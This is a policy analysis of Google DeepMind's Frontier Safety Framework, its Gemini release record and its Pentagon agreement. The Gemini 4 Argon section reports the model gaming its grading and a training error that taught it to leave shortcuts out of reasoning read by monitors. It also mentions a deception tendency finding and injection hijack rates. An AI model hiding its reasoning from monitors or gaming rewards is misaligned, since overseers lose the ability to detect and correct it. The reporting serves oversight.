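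The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in Google's decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was simply research. The lab did not define "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers wanted a safety case to specify what would make it expire, since it relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are deliberately improving. Still, they called the argument unusually explicit and credited Google DeepMind for publishing it, because they could not have found these faults otherwise.

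### Who can stop a release

Google may release a model that has reached a tracked or critical level only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google does not name this body in version 3.1. Version 2.0 listed bodies that might approve a response plan, including the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, which Shane Legg leads, but Google had removed the names by version 3.0.

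Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance, in which Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" and that there are ways to escalate a concern. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework still does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Koray Kavukcuoglu has had the final say on the lab's major decisions since August 2026, but the published text does not settle whether he could go ahead with a release if a council refused.

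The Framework gives nobody outside Google's management the power to block a release. Google can bring in outside experts "as needed", and it "aims" to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not dealt with.

Google uses outsiders more than the Framework requires. For Gemini 3 Pro, independent groups used their own methods to test for every kind of severe risk the Framework covers, and Google reported some unflattering results. One group found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that the model was too poor at stealth to cause severe harm that way. But Google chose the testers, and its staff decided what the findings meant for the release.

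An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired and staffed by outside academics, had to approve a study measuring manipulation by a chatbot. Google recruited 610 people online and compared how far their views and behaviour changed after they either talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read flashcards. The lab can therefore give independent people a real decision when it wants to, but it has not given them one over releasing a model to hundreds of millions of users.

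### What Google has promised

Some of the Framework's commitments are firm. Google must assess every new frontier model before its first general release, hold back a model that has reached a threshold until an internal body accepts the risk, and write a safety case for a model at a critical level. Version 3.1 also removed the words "for example" from the sentence introducing Google's conditions for accepting a risky model. In version 3.0, those words had left room for other conditions.

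The security levels are recommendations. Google presents them as the minimum that the whole field should adopt and says its own security may often be better. But Google can use a lower level if it considers the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same level. It can also publish a model's weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

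Other commitments depend on what Google's competitors do. Google writes that some measures protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, most strongly about level 4 security for a model that can automate AI research. When deciding whether to release a model, Google may also count the extra risk from it as low if another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

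This condition is logical because keeping Gemini from attackers protects few people if they can already get the same help elsewhere, and a careful developer that falls behind may lose its influence over the rest. But every developer can reason the same way, and then the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. An additional model can also add risk even when similar ones exist, because attackers can try it after the others refuse. Demis Hassabis has warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, and this condition would let Google lower its standards to match theirs without breaking its own rules.

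### Four versions in two years

Google published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer to adopt such a document. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The autonomy threshold concerned a model that could acquire resources and keep copies of itself running. The current version has no separate threshold for this. Google also aimed to test its models every time their effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. The current version sets no fixed intervals. Fixed intervals are crude, but outsiders can at least check whether a company has kept to them.

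Version 2.0, released in February 2025, added a recommended security level for each threshold and a more consistent procedure for applying safeguards, including safety cases. It also introduced an exploratory approach to models that might deceive their developers.

Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers and extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The second change matters because a model might do serious damage inside Google before any customer uses it.

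Google also redefined its critical levels in version 3.0 to measure likely real-world harm more than ability alone. Under the old rules, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross even the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another. Google's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a model can know more biology without being more help to someone building a weapon, and Google kept its safeguards in place anyway. Models can also still reach the new threshold, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in August 2026. But because Google can change its thresholds as its models approach them, someone independent needs to review the changes.

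Version 3.1 added the tracked levels and the higher security standard. Google also changed the wording on internal deployments from "large scale" to "high-risk". This is mostly an improvement, because a single model with access to security systems may be more dangerous than thousands of copies that summarise emails. But Google judges which uses are risky, and that is harder to verify than size.

The biggest change in version 3.1 was to misalignment. Version 3.0 had two critical levels for it. A model reached the lower level when Google could no longer rule out that, without added safeguards, it might seriously undermine human control. It reached the higher level when this was true even with people or software monitoring its written reasoning. Both levels were only illustrative, and Google attached no release conditions to either. Version 3.1 turned the lower level into a tracked level with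 almost the same definition, and reaching it now triggers regular risk assessments and, where needed, safeguards. This is a clear gain, but Google now classes the danger as significant rather than severe, so a model that reaches this level does not need a safety case.

Google has since removed the higher level. In version 3.0, it had no safeguard for that level and wrote that it was still researching one. Removing the level makes the document tidier, and the thresholds for AI research may cover some of the same models. However, Google no longer has a named warning level for the point at which reading a model's reasoning stops being enough, and much of its current plan for detecting a scheming model depends on that reading.

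### Changing the text, and what the law requires

Google can amend the Framework at any time without outside approval, though "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each new version. In version 3.0 Google promised to update the text at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only to review it. Google issued press releases for the first three versions but not for version 3.1, which it mentioned in a note added to the blog post about version 3.0.

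Google's freedom to change the Framework has benefits. Nobody in 2024 could have written good tests for the models of 2026, and most of what Google added in April makes the Framework stronger. But that freedom would also let a future management weaken it under commercial pressure, and staff who objected would have no rule to appeal to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits this freedom a little. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, use outside assessors, protect model weights and govern the process internally. Developers must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. These requirements may be why version 3.1 has a governance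 section and says "reviewed" where an earlier version said "updated".

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Google has signed the accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance that involves writing a safety framework. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a template for such a framework, with headings for who is responsible for each risk, how soon the developer expects to reach higher levels of danger, and what independent assessors do after release. Google's public framework has no timelines and names nobody as responsible, though the company may tell regulators more than it publishes.

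Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to satisfy these laws, while Google seems to have kept everything in one. The GovAI author tentatively welcomed this. One advantage is that Google's voluntary promises are harder to separate from its legal duties, so breaking a promise may also break the law. But a single document also gives Google's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, because California's law requires Google to follow what it has written but lets it decide how much to write. If Google named the person who can block a release, or the test score that would trigger a block, a prosecutor would have something definite to enforce.

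## How Google has applied its safety rules to Gemini releases

Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google may not release a model that has reached a threshold until an internal body accepts the remaining risk. No public evidence shows that this rule has ever stopped a Gemini model. Google has added safeguards to some models, released one in stages over two weeks and, in 2025, published a safety report three weeks late. Its longest period of restraint came before it had the framework or a public chatbot.

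### The chatbots Google kept back

Google presented LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021. It did not make LaMDA a public product, and when it began letting outsiders try the model in August 2022, it limited them to a few set tasks. A month later DeepMind described its own chatbot, Sparrow, which it had trained to follow 23 rules and to support factual claims with evidence from the web. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind treated Sparrow as research and never released it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

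One explanation for the delay is that Google worried about harm. These chatbots made up facts and could be offensive, and people tended to trust them. In June 2022, a Google engineer told the press that LaMDA was sentient. That December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In the Time interview where he advised against moving fast, Hassabis also said that DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow in 2023.

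The other explanation is that Google was protecting its search business. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of which appears beside search results. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for adverts, and each answer costs more to produce than a page of search results. Google therefore had a reason not to release LaMDA even if it was harmless.

The timing favours the business explanation. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and ran it on a version of LaMDA, which still produced false statements. An advertisement for Bard showed it getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg reported in April that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Google said the manager had passed the concerns to senior leaders,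 who approved a limited, experimental launch. Although the chatbot had not become much safer since ChatGPT's release, waiting had become a much greater business risk, and Google had declared the "code red" over search that Nolan describes.

The earlier caution may still have been sincere. Caution and the search business both favoured waiting, so nobody at Google had to choose between them. Sparrow is better evidence of real caution because DeepMind had no advertising business to protect, although it rarely made consumer products anyway. In both cases the worry was mostly about false or offensive answers, which are far less serious than the catastrophe Legg had in mind.

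### The record since 2025

The table sets out five releases for which the Framework's thresholds mattered, including the alert thresholds that lie slightly below the critical levels.

| Model | First public access | Safety report | Main finding | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card on 16 April, 17-page update on 28 April | Crossed the alert threshold for cyber attack | Released it as "experimental" before publishing any results |
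| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Model card in August | Crossed the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons; for a time Google could not rule out the critical level | Released it to subscribers with safeguards in place |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Framework report with the launch | Crossed the alert threshold for cyber attack | Released it with the kinds of safeguards it already used |
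| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Model card in August | Reached the redefined threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Released it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Report of more than 90 pages in October | No significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research | Gave it to vetted organisations on 30 September, then to everyone |

Deep Think is the clearest example of the Framework affecting a release, because Google added safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Google still released the model despite this uncertainty.

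### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

In a report to the OECD, Google (2025) called gradual deployment "a critical risk mitigation" and described testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted outsiders, then to a small portion of its users. Google phased in Gemini 2.0's ability to handle several types of media this way, through trusted testers and a limited set of countries. Outside groups, including a government body, designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5.

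Google submitted that report on 22 April 2025. It had put Gemini 2.5 Pro online, free to the public, on 25 March. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published nothing about safety testing. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". There was still no card a week later, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) published *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

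Google's head of product for Gemini had meanwhile explained to TechCrunch that Google considered the model an "experimental" release. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, includes the remark in its timeline of the case, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

The "experimental" label is a poor reason to withhold a safety report. A model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, and the label changes neither. If anything, people need the test results more when a product is unfinished. The label would have made sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, but Google was also making the model widely available to American college students.

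Critics said Google had broken promises to several governments. At the White House in July 2023, it had agreed to publish reports, including safety test results, on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It accepted a similar code from the G7 countries that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment.

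Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. The card lacked key results, such as how the model responded when testers tried to get bioweapon instructions out of it. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw a race to the bottom, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He thought Google either had not finished testing or had decided to withhold the results until every user had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version.

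On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. According to TIME, it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed Google's alert threshold for hacking, and the model had been open to anybody for more than a month before the public could read about it.

Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May. Bankston had already objected that this might leave out versions adapted for jobs such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Google also changes its models between major releases. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a blogger's review from the previous generation, noted that Google improves them "incrementally and silently". A report written once per family may therefore describe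 a model that people no longer use.

The dispute returned on 29 August, when PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Britain's AI Security Institute and outside experts, including the testing firms Apollo Research and Dreadnode. The Institute received the model only after its public release.

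Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. Google said it had assessed the model's risks before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The White House pledge, as reported, set no deadline for publishing the report, so publishing it late arguably satisfied the wording. But the report would have been most useful on the day people gained access to the model, and the pledge would have required very little if Google could delay the report indefinitely.

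Google's position is weakest on its promise to disclose outside testing. When Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, Google did not answer. The update of 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google took about five months to name the British institute, and did so only under pressure from lawmakers. PauseAI similarly called the late report a breach of the commitments' spirit, but the silence about government testing an explicit violation. Google faced no penalty for either because the commitments were voluntary.

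The delay is not known to have caused severe harm, and the model tested below every critical level. Still, Google chose to postpone the safety report rather than the launch.

### Gemini 3 and the promise not to launch

With its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, Google fixed the main faults that its critics had found in the spring. At the launch in November 2025, it published a report on how the model measured up against the Framework's thresholds. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the British institute had early access, and it names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent evaluators.

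It is hard to say whether the critics deserve the credit, because Google would soon have had to publish more anyway. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and California had passed SB 53 in September.

The same progress report partly explains who approves a release, which the Framework leaves open. Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases". A separate AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members offers recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. Some of Alphabet's directors therefore discuss the founders' original concern, but their council only advises, and the forum inside the lab decides whether to release a model. Google does not say whether the forum has ever refused a release.

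In July 2026 Helen King, the lab's vice president for responsibility, told Axios that if a model were reaching a critical capability level without the appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*). She added that no model had yet reached that point, citing tests that Google runs throughout development.

King's promise is clearer than most of the Framework, and breaking it would embarrass Google. But Google can still launch a model above a critical level if it considers the mitigations appropriate, so whether a launch keeps the promise depends largely on how Google judges its own safeguards. Google's earlier uncertainty about Deep Think also complicates her claim about the record. In August 2026, weeks after she spoke, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash even though the model had reached the redefined threshold for chemical and biological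 weapons.

### Restricted releases

The promise also depends on what counts as a launch. When King spoke, Google was giving more researchers, governments and biosecurity groups access to its models and agents. Axios reported that, under the Framework, Google treats this access as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment.

Giving vetted users access first reduces the risk of misuse. A vaccine researcher whose identity Google has checked is much less likely to build a weapon than a random member of the public, and Google can quickly cut off a small group. If a new model can find flaws in software, early access also lets the people who maintain that software find them before criminals do.

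Google applied this reasoning on a large scale with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program for cybersecurity defenders, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. The programme was less than a month old but had signed up more than 650 organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Members and Google's internal teams received a version without the usual cyber guardrails, because defenders have little use for a model that refuses to discuss attacks.

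"Low-risk" is a less accurate description of this arrangement. If each organisation gave the model to only ten people, 6,500 people would have it, and a thief could get access by stealing just one of their accounts. Vetting also addresses only misuse, not the risk that the model causes harm against its user's wishes. A model that did this could do a lot of damage in the systems that security companies have access to. Their expertise may help them notice a problem sooner, but they would be relying on it in place of some of Google's safeguards.

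The same worry applies to use by Google's own staff. Riley reported that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon, some to rewrite large parts of the company's software, before critics had a public launch to object to.

The restriction was also looser than it seemed. On 15 September, a model called "3.8 Flash" appeared on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google later confirmed the model was Argon. Some unvetted members of the public could apparently question Argon two weeks before the vetted defenders received it, though answering questions on a website is much less risky than working as an agent without cyber guardrails.

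### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind published a safety and security report that month, which is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It covers the risks the Framework covers, attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and whether Argon recognises when it is being tested and deliberately does badly. It also has a section on cheating and on actions beyond what the user asked for.

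On the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) summarised some of the results. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading.

Google also reported a training error, which is probably its most useful disclosure for other developers. It had penalized a model for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, but accidentally also applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before acting. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by still taking them but leaving them out of its reasoning.

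Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, so anyone judging the training by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it had worked well. But the error had taught the model to be less open about what it was doing, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This matters for Argon because one of its safeguards is a set of monitors that read its written reasoning, watch its actions, and can stop it if it goes further than the user intended. If training teaches a model to leave its shortcuts out of the reasoning, the monitors can judge only its actions, and a shortcut can look like ordinary work. Emmons and colleagues had found that models struggle to hide their reasoning when a task is hard enough to require it. The training error suggests that this protection is weaker when a model can take a shortcut without having to write about it.

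Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is sensible, but the error shows that a mistake in the training setup can override it, so developers also need to compare what a model writes with what it does, as Google evidently did here. Google deserves credit for publishing the figures, which let other companies look for the same mistake, when it could have withheld them with little risk of anyone finding out.

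Some of Argon's other safety results are also selling points. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, instructions hidden in the material a model was reading hijacked Argon 0.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, according to 凤凰网. Businesses will pay for an agent that is hard to hijack, so this result is little evidence of what Google would do if safety and sales conflicted.

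### Whether safety has delayed a Gemini

The longest known delay to a Gemini model had a different cause. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Nolan counted three missed deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on Google's failure to prioritize coding, and one of them said the company had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

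A Google spokesperson said that 3.5 Pro was in testing and acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents. Testing could include safety tests, but nobody at Google gave safety as the reason for the delay. In August 2026 the company would have had a strong incentive to cite safety, because the alternative explanation was that its model was not good enough. The delay is therefore evidence that Google will hold back a model for poor performance, but not that it will do so for safety.

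Google has also withdrawn a feature after release. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users found that it produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. The feature stayed off for about six months. Google is evidently willing to disable part of a product, but here it was responding to public ridicule, and the pictures were unrelated to the severe risks the Framework covers.

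Argon is the release most likely to have been delayed on safety grounds. Google limited it to vetted users for thirteen days. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such capabilities "requires a phased approach", and Google said it was still strengthening safeguards against the model's use in cyber attacks and weapons development. Waiting probably hurt Google, because Argon was its first new-generation flagship in ten months and the company had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

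However, Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the wait came from Google's own rules and how much from a wish to stay on good terms with Washington. Giving security companies early access was also good marketing. If attackers beat Argon's safeguards much less often on 13 October than on 30 September, that would mean Google had used the delay to make the model safer.

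## What became of the promise against military use

When DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, they reportedly got Google to promise to keep their technology out of military use. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The promise has conflicted with Google's interests more directly than any of DeepMind's other early commitments, and staff who opposed the Pentagon deal have documented in unusual detail how it came about.

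### The promises of 2014 and 2018

Accounts differ on what the promise covered. TIME reported that it ruled out surveillance as well as military uses, while other accounts mention only military uses. An interviewer told Hassabis that the contract had barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In his answer, quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Hassabis defended Google's later decisions but did not dispute the interviewer's description of the contract.

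No one was clearly responsible for enforcing the promise once the ethics board from the sale had lapsed. According to TIME, Google soon replaced that board with a company-wide policy, the AI Principles.

Google wrote the Principles after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

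In the Principles, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Turner credits the Principles with Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

Also in 2018, all three founders signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, organised the pledge. DeepMind itself also signed, as did Jeff Dean of Google.

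The 2014 promise, as reported, covered any military use of DeepMind's technology. The Principles applied to all of Google's AI but let Google sell it to armed forces for purposes other than weapons, such as logistics. The pledge covered only weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Google could therefore sell a general-purpose model to an army without breaking the Principles, and arguably without its executives breaking the pledge. But if the model used DeepMind's research, the sale would break the original promise.

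### How the technology reached militaries

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to Israel. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the two companies agreed not to shut the services down or deny them to particular parts of the government. Leaked training materials later showed that Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects.

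Google's cloud division had bundled DeepMind's technology into the software it sold to governments and militaries. One DeepMind employee told TIME in April 2024 that the lab might once have been unhappy about defence work, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

On 16 May 2024, nearly 200 people at the lab, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter to its leaders. The signatories asked the leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to keep such users out in future. They stressed that they were not taking a position on any particular conflict.

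Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms of service. She mostly addressed what the lab would build, but the staff had asked who was using its technology. Several Google workers had told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what government customers do on its cloud, so it would struggle to check whether they followed the terms. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands.

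Google told TIME that Nimbus was for ordinary ministries using its commercial cloud and was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Even if that is accurate, the 2014 promise had by then lapsed in practice, without any announcement. The 2023 merger had made it very hard to keep, because DeepMind's researchers were now building Gemini with the rest of Google, and the lab no longer had a separate technology that Google could withhold from some customers.

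### The change to the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google announced new AI Principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He later explained that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win, and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

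That is only partly true. The 2018 Principles did apply this test to technologies that might do harm in general, but Google listed weapons and surveillance separately, as uses of AI it would not pursue. A company makes such a list to avoid weighing the question again each time a customer asks. Whatever one thinks of the new policy, Turner was right when he told colleagues on his last day at the lab that Hassabis could not both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing had changed.

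Hassabis may well have changed his mind sincerely. War had returned to Europe since he signed the pledge, and a person can reasonably conclude that a rule from 2018 no longer suits the world. But if so, the promise failed in a way the founders had not anticipated when they sought independence from Google. They had wanted protection from Google's executives, but one of the founders helped remove the restriction.

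### The Pentagon agreement

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post. Turner writes that on 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Google signed on 27 April, more than two months before the deadline, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

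The full text is not public. The Information first reported the terms, citing an anonymous source, and a defence official then confirmed the "lawful use" language to the outlet behind Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The reported terms are:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. Its classified networks handle work such as planning missions and targeting weapons.
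- Both sides agree that the AI is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used for" either. The reference to weapons includes the selection of targets.
- Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

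Critics call the limits non-binding mainly because they are worded with "should not", which expresses an expectation. A lawyer drafting a prohibition would normally write "shall not". The reported terms also do not define "appropriate" oversight. If Google thought a use inappropriate and the government thought it lawful, the government could go ahead. The surveillance limit covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect people outside the United States.

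That leaves the law as the main restraint, and Turner doubts it restrains much. He points out that the Pentagon had killed more than 150 people in strikes on boats off Venezuela and called the strikes legal. He adds that legislators wrote surveillance laws before AI could profile a whole population from data the government already holds.

The "should not" clause has some value, because if the Pentagon ignored it and the public found out, Google could complain and Congress could ask questions. But classified networks are often air-gapped, meaning physically separate from the internet, so Google would probably not see what the military was asking Gemini to do.

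### Google's case for the deal

A Google spokesperson said the company was proud to support national security and cited logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as examples of its work. Google stressed that it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models, not building special ones. It also said it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the staff who objected. In a memo, the company told them that it "proudly" works with the military.

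A serious argument for this is that authoritarian governments will use AI in their armed forces, so a democracy that goes without it may be unable to defend itself or its allies. It is also odd to want a company to decide what an elected government's army may do, since voters cannot remove the head of Google. The Pentagon also had a practical reason to refuse vendors the final say, because officers cannot base plans on software that its supplier might restrict during a crisis.

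This argument supports selling AI to the Pentagon much better than it supports these terms. Turner grants that the US must adopt autonomous weapons or lose to authoritarian states, but answers that Google could still supply AI for some uses and decline others. A company that negotiates limits before it signs is choosing what to sell, not overruling a general during a battle, and the government can buy elsewhere.

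However, Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his limits, so Google's choice was probably between terms like these and no deal. Refusing would have put more at risk than a $200 million contract. In a memo to senior colleagues, Turner had predicted that Google would give in, partly because of its large share of government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, had speculated in 2025 that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons. Neither man had direct evidence of Google's motives, but political risk explains the decision more convincingly than the money, because $200 million is a small sum for Alphabet.

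### Turner's campaign

Turner's essay is one participant's account. He avoids quoting private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of those conversations. He began in January 2026 by objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies, after federal agents shot and killed two people. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business and got no reply.

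When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted terms, he turned his attention to the military deal. He thought Google could easily replace 100 ordinary engineers but not Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed the 2018 pledge. He also preferred to rely on one person because executives could split a group by offering some members large bonuses to stay. In late February he organised a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines, and about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two.

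In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Eighteen of the signatures came from Google DeepMind, and Turner says he was responsible for eight. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google, which had already dropped one military contract after protests. This is the best evidence that staff had any effect in 2026, although they did not persuade Google to refuse the deal. The officials' doubts may have delayed it, but fear that Google would back out may also have given the Pentagon more reason to insist on a contract without a veto.

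Turner meanwhile used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It would bar Google's AI from systems that select and attack targets unless people had appropriate control over each engagement, and would bar anyone from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who were not already under investigation. Missile defences would be exempt. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal opinions behind the intended uses and decline any use that failed its standards.

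The proposal also called for a seven-person review body under the chief scientist. The body could only advise, but Google would have to list any overrides in a yearly report to its AI staff. Turner gave the cloud division two of the seats and capped delays at ten days to make the plan easier to accept.

Dean had lunch with Turner on 17 March but did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not answer his first message. After a reminder, one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. Turner pointed out the July deadline and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but got no reply. Google signed before anyone had given him an assessment.

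If this account is accurate, Google never had to reject the proposal, because nobody with authority read it in time, even though the head of the lab had asked for an evaluation. Turner admits that the policy staff might have had reasons he did not know about. His inference from the contract that Dean did not threaten to leave is weaker, because Dean could have pushed hard and lost. Turner also mentions one unnamed senior person who was working to stop the deal.

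Turner resigned after the signing. When he wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, a director of security for Android. Dean left in August but did not link his departure to the Pentagon.

### The April letter and the limits of petitions

On the day of the signing, hundreds of employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could not otherwise know about harmful uses or stop them. Counts of the signatures differ, probably because employees kept adding their names. The Next Web reported more than 560 in *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* and more than 580 in *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Fortune gave close to 600, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) gave more than 600, including over 20 directors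 and vice presidents.

Even the highest count of signatories is about 0.3% of Google's workforce and less than a sixth of the number who signed the Maven petition. The letter also came when the talks were nearly over. Turner signed it although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. Still, the demand fit the problem, because a rule against particular uses has little effect on a network that Google cannot monitor.

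In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that staff have rarely had direct power, but have usually exerted influence by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened this leverage since 2018. Companies also had more to lose by refusing, because the Pentagon was by then punishing one that had refused.

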